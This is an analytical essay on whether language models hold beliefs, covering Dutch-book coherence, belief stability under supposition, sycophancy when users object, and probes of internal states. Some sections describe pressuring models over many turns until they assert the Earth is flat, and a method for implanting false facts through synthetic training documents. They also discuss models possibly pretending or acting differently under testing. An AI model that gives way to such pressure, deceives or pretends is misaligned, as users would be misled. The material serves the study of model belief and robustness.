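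A bettor can profit from this. At these prices, the model will pay \$30 for a bet that returns \$100 if A happens and \$40 for the same bet on B. It will also accept \$30 for a bet on which it must pay out \$100 if either happens. If A or B happens, it collects \$100 and pays out \$100. If neither does, none of the bets pays out. Either way, it has spent \$70 on bets and received \$30, so it loses \$40. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person unsure which of the three opinions was right could avoid it by taking their weighted average, which gives 21 percent for A, 25 percent for B and 46 percent for either.

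Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. A model that divides its probability among several rankings of three options may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It might then pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

People are incoherent too, and Goldstein accepts that they still have beliefs. He thinks human mistakes are disturbances in a general tendency to choose sensibly, whereas a model's mistakes follow directly from its token probabilities. Those probabilities would then explain the model's behavior better than beliefs and desires do.

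Smolin and Wilder's results count against this last step. Their formula treats a model as choosing mostly according to a degree of belief, with some random variation, and it predicts the strongest models' decisions well. Token probabilities determine each answer, but we can't use them to predict the answer to a new prompt without running the model on that prompt. Goldstein also objects that a model's outputs don't come from combining beliefs with desires, as human actions do. Yet when the stated costs change, the strongest models change their decisions at roughly the right point. He could reply that the internal process is still the wrong kind, but an interpretationist would give this little weight.

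The claim that models must be incoherent is also too strong. Goldstein assumes that a model will spread its probability over several answers, because it learns from varied text and its training discourages extreme predictions. But a model that reasons first could average the three opinions and then put nearly all its probability on the answer "21 percent." Developers can also reward good forecasts in post-training. Goldstein allows that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

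Smolin and Wilder used single events, so their results can't show whether models are incoherent across conversations. Good results on one kind of coherence don't guarantee good results on the other. Yamin and colleagues found that, in their medical tasks, models whose decisions fitted their probabilities well didn't always give probabilities that fitted one another.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for Dutch books in the forecasts of 15 models. Andrews and Sarkar asked each model, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. On the same measure, Goldstein's invented model loses about 13 cents,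 or \$40 on three \$100 bets.

Goldstein is right that models can be incoherent, and some are worse than his example. Even against GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor could guarantee a profit of at least a tenth of a cent in 48 of 100 cases, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make its incoherence about ten times worse. But losing a fifth of a cent on the dollar is a weak reason to deny that a model has beliefs, since people's probabilities are often incoherent too. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. All 15 models predict the next word, so next-word prediction alone can't explain why one is about a hundred times as easy to exploit as another.

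## A model that is contradicted

Users often tell a chatbot that it is wrong, and sometimes it then changes its answer, as the small model that Dutta and colleagues tested did. People also change their minds when somebody contradicts them, and we don't usually infer that they never believed their first answer. A model's change of answer may not show that it lacked a belief either.

### Supposing something else is true

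In *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb (2014) works out how firm the beliefs of a perfectly rational person have to be. He takes from David Hume the idea that belief is a steady state of mind, and proposes that a rational person believes something just in case her credence in it is stably high. It has to stay high when she supposes anything that she doesn't disbelieve:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(X) \iff P(X \mid Y) > r \;\text{ for every } Y \text{ she does not disbelieve, where } P(Y) > 0$$

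Here $P(X \mid Y)$ is her credence in $X$ supposing that $Y$ is true, and $r$ is a threshold of at least one half.

One of Leitgeb's examples is about two lawns. Rain always wets both, and Tracey's sprinkler usually wets hers. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that Tracey's sprinkler was off. If they suppose that Tracey's lawn is wet, their credence falls to about 0.66, because either the sprinkler or rain could have wet it. With $r$ at one half, their belief survives. If they suppose that Tracey's lawn is wet and Jack's is dry, their credence falls to zero, since rain would have wet both. This doesn't count against their belief as long as they disbelieve that combination.

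If every possible supposition counted, a person could believe only what she was certain of. If none counted, belief would just be high credence, and a lottery ticket holder would believe that her ticket will lose. Under Leitgeb's condition, she needn't believe this, because she may regard it as an open possibility that the winning ticket is hers or her neighbor's, and on that supposition her credence that she will lose is only one half. The drawback is that credences alone don't determine beliefs. In the lawn example, six different sets of beliefs satisfy the condition.

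Stability under supposition differs from stability across wordings. A reworded question contains no new information, so it gives a believer no reason to change her answer. But a supposition may contain relevant information, so Leitgeb allows her credence to change as long as it stays above the threshold. A model could accept that Oslo is in Norway in every wording and still stop accepting it as soon as it was asked to suppose something else. Leitgeb's theory also can't represent Pierre's case, because it treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, regardless of what anyone calls the city.

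### Paris and Oslo

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn Leitgeb's yes-or-no condition into a score. They call it graded stability:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of suppositions } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of suppositions } x}$$

The suppositions are all the other statements in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and $t$ is a threshold for belief. Dies and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The table fills in this example with invented numbers and $t = 0.5$. Norminsk and Jamoates are made-up places.

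| Supposition | Probability that Paris is in France | Probability that Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Surat is in India | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| The other claim in this table's heading | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **Graded stability** | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Under Leitgeb's own condition, a single failure rules out belief, so the model wouldn't believe that Oslo is in Norway at all. A perfectly rational person couldn't be in this position, because if they believed that Oslo was in Norway, they would disbelieve that it was in Sweden.

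Dies and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things like Norminsk. For each statement, a probe gave probabilities for "true", "false" and "neither", and the researchers counted the most probable label as belief, disbelief or suspended judgment. They set $t$ at the lowest "true" probability among the statements that counted as beliefs. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, they applied another probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P." Whether probes can measure a model's beliefs is a separate question.

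For the median model, the average score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical indications and 0.74 for word definitions. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. The probability of a statement taken alone explained less than half of the variation in its score. The same statements tended to be unusually stable for their probability across models, though using the same sentences and kind of probe for every model could partly explain this.

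However, the score gives every supposition equal weight. In the city test, there were 1,212 statements that Llama 3.1 70B didn't disbelieve, so each belief was tested against 1,211 suppositions. Failing on a single rival such as "Oslo is in Sweden" would lower a score by less than 0.001, while a score of 0.88 would mean failing on about 145 suppositions. The full collection has only about four statements per real city, so nearly all of those failures must involve other cities, which have no bearing on where Oslo is. The score therefore seems to depend a good deal on how an irrelevant opening clause affects the model's internal state. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked statements similarly but gave scores much closer to 1, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores themselves.

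Dies and colleagues also checked whether low scores predict how a model behaves when a user doubts it. They paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability, and asked the model whether each was true or false. A user then objected three times without giving a reason, for example by saying "I'm not convinced." Let $u_0$ be the probability of the model's first answer before any objection and $u_k$ its probability after $k$ objections. The movement is the average change:

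$$M = \frac{|u_1-u_0| + |u_2-u_1| + |u_3-u_2|}{3}$$

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with subject medians of 0.011 to 0.026. The 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. $M$ also ignores direction. A model whose probability goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 has the same movement as one that goes from 0.9 down to 0.6, though the first has become more confident in its answer. So the experiment gives some evidence that graded stability predicts how much a model reacts to doubt, but it doesn't show how often the model gives in.

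### Getting a model to say that the Earth is flat

If we hear that a friend has moved out of Germany, we only have to change one belief. But giving up the belief that the Earth is round would mean rethinking navigation, time zones and astronomy. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) use the term "core beliefs" for beliefs that so much else depends on. They expected anyone who holds a core belief to protect it, even against an argument they can't answer.

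The researchers tested this with five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. After a model rejected a claim, they pressed it for up to 20 turns without offering specific evidence for the claim. They appealed to friendship, argued that the model only repeats its training data, used its earlier concessions against it and criticized its way of arguing. They counted a model as capitulating if it asserted the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

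The researchers got every model to give in. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained day and night by saying that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Some of the newer models resisted such appeals but gave in to a skeptical argument. The model first conceded that it couldn't check its own reasoning without relying on that reasoning. The researchers then argued that it had no grounds for rejecting any claim, including the false one. If that failed, they pointed out the patterns in its replies until it gave in. A model could have admitted that it couldn't answer the argument and kept its view anyway, but none of those that gave in did this.

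Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't reliably protect these five beliefs, which is a weaker claim than that the models don't hold them. A model counted as capitulating if it gave way at any turn in any of five runs, so one lapse in up to 100 replies was enough. Someone who accepts a proposition 99 times out of 100 believes it under the test of stable acceptance. Long philosophical challenges are also an unusual context for discussing the shape of the Earth. The experiment didn't compare these beliefs with less central ones, so it can't show whether models protect central beliefs more.

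Some of these replies also may not have been sincere. One prompt tells the model to state without caveats that the true claim is false. Other prompts tell it not to merely play along, and the researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that a model could be pretending without saying so. GPT-4o's description of the flat Earth would fit a change of mind or a story equally well.

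### "Are you sure?"

Everyday objections are much shorter, and they can make a model's answers better or worse. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, after which a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee recorded how often a model abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

The results depended on how much the model could write before answering again. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones when its replies could have at most 96 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent and corrected 43.2 percent. If $a$ is the share of questions it got right at first, $k$ the share of right answers it abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrected, its accuracy changes by

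$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k = 0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.057.$$

The objection raised the model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, even though it contained no information about the subject. Most of the changes under the longer limit seem to come from the model thinking again.

Lee also tested whether models abandon right answers and correct wrong ones because of a single tendency to change their answers. Lee trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers that a model would keep from those it would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on predictions made from the model's initial confidence alone when replies were short, but not when they were long. So the two kinds of change seem to have something in common when a model has little room to reason, but not when it has more.

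A model can also say it agrees with the user without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80 percent of its longer replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7 percent of its correct answers.

An objection may also supply an alternative answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of the user's suggested answer from the effect of asking again or saying that the model is wrong. The questions had short answers and were not multiple choice. Models corrected many of their mistakes when the user stated the correct answer, and abandoned many right answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. Adding "you are wrong" made little difference to how many mistakes they corrected. When the user objected without offering an alternative, models abandoned some right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

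This is less encouraging than Lee's result, but the tasks were different. In a multiple-choice question the right answer is among the options, and a model can often find it by comparing them. Asking a model again who wrote a book doesn't help if it can't recall the name.

Tran examined 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after the user asked it to answer again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of the mistakes, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent of them, depending on the phrasing. The mistakes were steady enough to look like false beliefs, but when the model could abstain, it did so on 94 percent of these questions and on 62 percent of those it had kept getting right. Many of the steady answers may have been guesses made only because the model had to answer.

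### Does giving way show a lack of belief?

Doubt from a user is ordinary, and it is poor evidence about the capital of Spain. If a model gives up the claim that Madrid is the capital whenever someone sounds doubtful, it accepts the claim only when nobody objects. Similarly, if a student changed every answer as soon as the teacher raised an eyebrow, we would suspect that he had been relying on her expression all along.

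On the other hand, Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief* the widely held view that a mental state has to respond to evidence in some way to count as a belief. Resisting objections is also not always a virtue. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 percent to 1.5 percent, and its accuracy stayed the same. The model had become more stubborn, which doesn't show that it had come to believe more.

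An objection is also a kind of testimony, and how much it should count depends on who makes it. Bayes' rule gives the odds on a claim $p$ after an objection:

$$\frac{P(p \mid \text{objection})}{P(\neg p \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(p)}{P(\neg p)} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid p)}{P(\text{objection} \mid \neg p)}$$

Suppose users object to 80 percent of wrong answers and to 10 percent of right ones. An objection then divides the odds that an answer is right by eight. A rational model with a credence of 0.9 would drop to about 0.53, and one with a credence of 0.999 would drop only to about 0.992. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, neither model should change its credence. So a large change may be reasonable for an obscure fact, but an objection should hardly change a model's confidence that 2 + 2 = 4.

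On Leitgeb's theory, a belief has to survive the objections that the believer leaves open, so even a reasonable change of mind can show that there was no belief. Suppose that a rational person leaves open the possibility that someone will object to her answer, and that her threshold for belief is a credence of one half. If her credence in the answer is 0.9, she can believe it, because the objection would lower her credence to about 0.53, which is still above the threshold. If her credence is 0.8, she can't, because the same objection would lower it to about 0.33.

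Leitgeb's condition seems too strict for everyday beliefs. We believe our friend lives in Germany, but we would stop believing it if she told us she had moved. Leitgeb can reply that we also believed she wouldn't tell us this, so the condition doesn't require our belief to survive her saying it. But then a belief can be stable merely because we rule out in advance the news that would overturn it. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) rejects the idea that rational belief has to be stable in this sense. It also points out that Leitgeb's condition concerns a person's credences and beliefs at a single time. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the person will keep those beliefs as new evidence comes in.

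The test of stable acceptance can allow for new evidence, as Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* do, if we compare only circumstances in which the subject has roughly the same evidence. A woman who hears that her friend has moved away from Germany still counts as having believed, until then, that the friend lived there.

A guest who says "I suppose you're right" to end an argument over dinner hasn't changed her mind, and her reply isn't sincere assent. A model's concession may also be mere politeness, but we can explain it that way only if the model goes on treating its original answer as true elsewhere. Otherwise we could explain away any change of answer as politeness.

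### An experiment to tell them apart

A model that changes its answer when contradicted may be revising its view rationally, pleasing the user or wavering. Tran's design comes close to separating these, but it doesn't vary how reliable the user is, so a model that adopts whatever answer the user states could be trusting the user or humoring them.

A better experiment would start with facts that a model accepts in many wordings. In some conversations, the user would only make a neutral request to answer again, to measure how often the answer changes without contradiction. In the others, the user would report a particular wrong answer from a source whose record the model has seen. The source would have been right on either 19 or 5 of 20 similar questions. The user would either insist on the source's answer or present it as something to check, with no preference for either answer. The model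 would have room to reason before replying.

Later in the same conversation, it would have to make a choice that depends on the fact and affects somebody else. If the fact is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, it might book a flight for a colleague who has to visit the country's parliament. The three explanations predict different results:

| | Rational revision | Pleasing the user | Wavering |
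|---|---|---|---|
| **A neutral request to answer again** | The answer rarely changes | The answer rarely changes | The answer often changes |
| **A reliable source instead of an unreliable one** | It gives way much more | Little difference | Little difference |
| **A user who insists instead of passing the answer on** | Little difference | It gives way much more | Little difference |
| **The later choice** | Fits the new answer | Often fits the old answer | Fits neither reliably |

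If the model is revising its answer rationally, the change doesn't count against the claim that it believed the original answer. If it is only pleasing the user, we should leave those replies out of the test, as Kripke leaves out insincere assent. If it wavers, its lapses count as failures to accept the proposition, and enough of them would put the model in the gap.

A thoroughly sycophantic model might also book the flight to Sydney, because the user would want it to. Its later choice would look like rational revision, but it would still give way to an insistent user whose source had been wrong 15 times out of 20. Insistence can be weak evidence, though, since people tend to insist when they are sure. The experimenter could reduce this problem by telling the model that a coin toss decided whether the user would insist.

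## A model trained on a false fact, and what its internal states add

In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. Researchers have trained a language model to output the false claim that the amendment passed, by 52 percent to 48. Experiments like this avoid a problem with the earlier cases, where nobody knows exactly what a model had learned about Al Shashai or Stiglitz. Researchers who choose a false fact and train a model on it know what text it was given, and can check afterwards how widely it relies on the fact.

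Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in language models to test whether the models treat them like facts learned in pretraining.

### Implanting a fact

For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the Kansas description, high turnout in conservative counties carried the amendment, and a ban on abortion after six weeks took effect at once. A language model then planned, wrote and revised documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about \$80 per fact.

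They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chatbot model from Meta, to predict the text of these documents. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the top of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, models tended to bring up the implanted fact when it wasn't relevant.

For comparison, the researchers put the false account in a system prompt, a set of instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. They also tried changing particular weights directly, but this often altered one detail without altering the rest of the story, and it did badly throughout.

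Some tests used tasks where the false fact was only indirectly relevant. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast their ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Both the trained and the prompted models generally relied on the false facts in these tasks.

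The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, but trained models usually kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, it switched between the false account and the true one in at most about 10 percent of cases.

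The training documents were all in English, yet the trained models gave the false answers about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. Facts in the ECLeKTic test carried over between languages much less reliably, but each came from a single article rather than 40,000 documents. The questions could also make recall easier by mentioning both possible answers, for example by asking whether the amendment passed or failed.

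### Which facts take hold

Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by how plausible they would seem to the model before training.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did it survive scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia gave up its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Generally |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Generally |
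| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not |

Training worked better when the model had already assigned a higher probability to the false answer. This prior probability explained about 60 percent of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Blatant errors also required more varied documents. For one of them, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, with the same total amount of training, lowered the share of false answers from 80 to 50 percent.

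These scores can overstate how often a model accepts a fact, because the researchers left out unclear replies and refusals. On direct questions about events after its original training data ended, the trained model refused 20 percent of the time. If it gave the false answer in 95 percent of its remaining replies, it would have accepted the false fact only 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 percent of the time, which is below the illustrative threshold of 0.9. The original model already leaned toward many of these false answers, because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising.

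### Kansas and gravity

The Kansas fact is one of the successes. The model still said that the amendment had passed after being told that it had just been trained on something false. It said so again when asked to find the false belief in a text about the vote, though it first made a muddled objection about the six-week ban. It also defended that claim through a long debate. A model that had the false account only in its prompt corrected it in the first two situations. These are single conversations, but they fit the general results for earlier events. If the trained model also accepts the fact in ordinary wordings and relies on it in related tasks, it passes the test of stable acceptance, and we can say that it falsely believes the amendment passed.

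Trained models often gave up an implanted fact when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. This doesn't count against the view that they had believed it, because the search results were new evidence. The original model was about as easy to sway with search results that supported the false facts.

Training failed to make the model stably accept a false law of gravity, an inverse cube law under which doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

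Students ask chatbots to solve problems and to check their work, so both are ordinary circumstances. If the model reliably uses the law in one and rejects it in the other, it is in the gap. Like Pierre, it doesn't waver, and we can predict its answer from the kind of task. But it has all the information it needs to notice the conflict, which Pierre lacks.

Asking a model to find the error in a text implies that there is one. The model may have picked out the law only because it was the most suspicious claim. A fairer test would mix texts that state the right law with texts that state the wrong one, and ask the model whether each is correct. If the model accepted the false law in that test, we could treat its earlier rejection as a response to a leading question.

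### Is the model only pretending?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can't assume a model believes what researchers have trained into it. The model may be playing a role, for example. We have to check, and that is no easier than checking for any other belief.

Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions but often dropped the pretense when told to examine its reasoning. It also dropped the pretense in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. When the false fact was a subtle error or concerned an earlier event, the trained models kept to it much more often in those situations than the pretending model did.

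The researchers also trained models on conversations that came with an instruction to pretend the fact was true. Once they removed the instruction, the models no longer gave the false answer. So training a model to pretend has a different effect from training it on documents that present the fact as true.

A notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false made little difference unless the errors were blatant. The models could recognize such notices when asked about them, but training on the documents still changed their answers. This is an irrational way to acquire a belief, but people also come to believe things just from hearing them often, and we don't deny that they believe them.

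### How a probe works

Representationalists also want to know what happens inside the model. When a model processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer of the network. Each list reflects that token and the ones before it. A probe for truth receives these numbers rather than the sentence itself. It usually takes the list for the last token, since only that list can reflect the whole sentence.

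A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$. A sentence that produces $h = (1.5, 0)$ gets a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88. One that produces $h = (-0.5, 0)$ gets a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12. To train the probe, researchers give it many sentences they have labeled true or false and adjust $w$ and $b$ until its outputs match the labels.

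Slocum and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on general knowledge and then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the correct claim as false. Success rates were high for both trained and prompted models, except on the most blatantly false claims.

### Why early probes failed

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes can appear to detect truth when they are detecting something else. They first rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains probes on labeled sentences, for an older model, LLaMA 30B. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of a set of scientific statements, though they were trained only on other subjects.

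They then added "not" to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The probes' accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18 percent, so these probes may have partly ignored it. Training the probes on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

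Another method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and trains it to minimize

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2,$$

where $p^+$ is the probe's output for the sentence and $p^-$ its output for the negation. The first term is small when the two add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did well by this formula but classified only 50 to 57 percent of sentences correctly. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the formula without any information about truth.

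Later probes handle negation better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work suggesting that models represent truth in two ways, one that works for all sentences and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Researchers can therefore train probes to look for the first.

More generally, a probe trained on labeled sentences may detect wide acceptance instead of truth, because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial sentences, and nearly all the true ones are widely accepted. Implanted facts help a little, because hardly anyone accepts that the Kansas amendment passed. If a probe classifies that claim as true, it isn't detecting what most people accept, though it could be detecting claims repeated often in the training documents.

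A probe's output also may not match the model's own opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys stocks accordingly.

### Four standards for an inner belief

The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed four standards for deciding whether an inner state is enough like a belief, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They treat each as a matter of degree. Only one is fully dispositional, meaning that it requires tendencies in what the model outputs.

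| Standard | What it requires | Is it dispositional? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled matters that the model should know | No, it is about how the state relates to the world |
| Coherence | Readings agree across rewordings, change with negation and extend to combinations of sentences | Partly, since it is about how the state would vary from one sentence to another |
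| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for cities, plants and numbers | No, it is about how the model encodes information |
| Use | The model relies on the state in working out what to output | Yes |

They include accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why models succeed at so many tasks. The standard allows for some false beliefs, so the Kansas model could still meet it. Coherence is close to the test of stable acceptance, but it applies to an inner state instead of answers. Without coherence, we couldn't say which of several readings was the model's view. Uniformity is a more practical requirement. We need it to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers we don't know, but a model that encoded truth differently for each subject might still keep track of what is true.

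The uncle example fails the standard of use. Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and seeing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. A probe that classifies sentences correctly doesn't provide this evidence by itself.

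Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they doubt that behavior can reveal stable beliefs. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument, since strong models' hypothetical bets and other decisions fitted their stated probabilities well. There is still reason to look inside, because a model could give consistent answers that it doesn't believe.

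### Credence from "yes" and "no"

Some inner states that represent the world aren't beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing that one is the head chef at a French restaurant with imagining it. If one isn't the head chef, only the belief is flawed, because part of a belief's purpose is to be true.

They argue that a model with only pretraining generally has no beliefs, because the function of its states is to help predict text. A state that represents the world falsely still serves that function if it predicts the text best. But post-training can reward truthful answers, and the model's states may then acquire the further function of being true, so they conclude that such models "might well have beliefs". Cameras, or training text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. One weakness, which they acknowledge, is that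 human raters can reward only what seems true to them.

Llama 3.3 had already been post-trained when Slocum and colleagues trained it on the false documents. Hofweber and colleagues allow that outsiders can change a model's beliefs by training it further. They think the norms of rationality still apply to the retrained model, as long as it still aims at truth. On their view, the gravity model is irrational if it believes that its law is true and also believes that the law is false.

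They also propose a way to calculate a model's credence from its token probabilities, which Keeling and Street doubted that anyone could do reliably. The researcher asks, "Is it the case that $p$?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, $A(p)$, and all the ways of saying no, $D(p)$. Then:

$$\mathrm{cr}(p)=\frac{A(p)}{A(p)+D(p)}$$

Suppose a model asked whether the Kansas amendment passed gives "yes" a total probability of 0.45, "no" 0.05, and replies such as "I can't discuss politics" the remaining 0.5. Its credence that it did is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

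The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think that they ought to if the model aims at truth. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which measures error by the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in $p$ and 0.6 in its negation. Its total error is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if $p$ is true and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if $p$ is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would lower the error in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605.

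The formula works for any proposition, but it measures how readily a model answers yes, which can differ from how confident the model is. A model that assigns rain a 70 percent probability might answer yes every time, which would give it a credence of 1. A model that answers "I don't know" 99 percent of the time, yes 0.9 percent and no 0.1 percent would get a credence of 0.9, though it almost never accepts the claim. The result also depends on a single wording, and models can lean toward yes or no regardless of subject. It is therefore better to treat the number as one piece of evidence about a model's credence than as a definition of it.

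### Belief or working assumption?

A defense lawyer may accept her client's innocence, in the technical sense of building her whole case on it, without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish such a working assumption from a belief. Both can guide a model's outputs, apply to many subjects and be fairly coherent, so an inner state could meet most of the standards for belief and still be only an assumption.

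A working assumption depends on practical stakes, so the lawyer may drop hers when a friend asks whether to hire the client. A belief is steadier across contexts and responds to evidence. To find out whether a model has a working assumption or a belief, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what it does. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about models that might hold different beliefs in different contexts.

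They borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that birds fly. We have to observe birds flying before we can ask what feathers contribute. Likewise, they think researchers should first study how models behave with different prompts, tools and prior conversations, and then look for the mechanisms, though they don't say that probes are useless.

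The argument is convincing about a probe applied in one setting. The harm experiment by Slocum and colleagues is closer to what Friedman and Duede want. It gives some reason to think that the trained models held the false fact as more than a working assumption, because they often kept to it when the stakes were high. But researchers could also apply probes in many settings and check whether the readings change with the stakes or the evidence. Behavioral tests also have a weakness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

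### When a probe and the answers disagree

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter probing test. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They then trained probes to separate true claims from false ones in 59 of these 60 subjects and tested the probes on the one left out. The probes still classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were all of the falsehoods about events after the original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

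So a claim like the one about Roman concrete can survive questioning while a probe classifies it as false. The questioning mostly involved the 70B model, though, so this isn't a clean conflict within one model. Slocum and colleagues also point out that the probe may be detecting something about the claim other than its falsehood. Their synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe seems to rely partly on how normal a claim sounds. The probe's result therefore may not mean that the model secretly knows the claim is false, since someone can remember that a story sounded odd when she read it and still believe it.

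Herrmann and Levinstein's standards suggest testing the probe's reading by changing the internal state it comes from. If the model's answers and decisions don't change, the model isn't using that state as a belief, and we should set the reading aside. If they change in the right way, and the state meets the other standards, the reading is good evidence of what the model believes, and a conflicting answer may be a lie. The same reasoning applies when a probe finds information that the answers lack, as with Llama-3B and the Arabic claims. If the model doesn't use that information when it answers in Arabic, the information isn't yet a belief that the model can express in Arabic.

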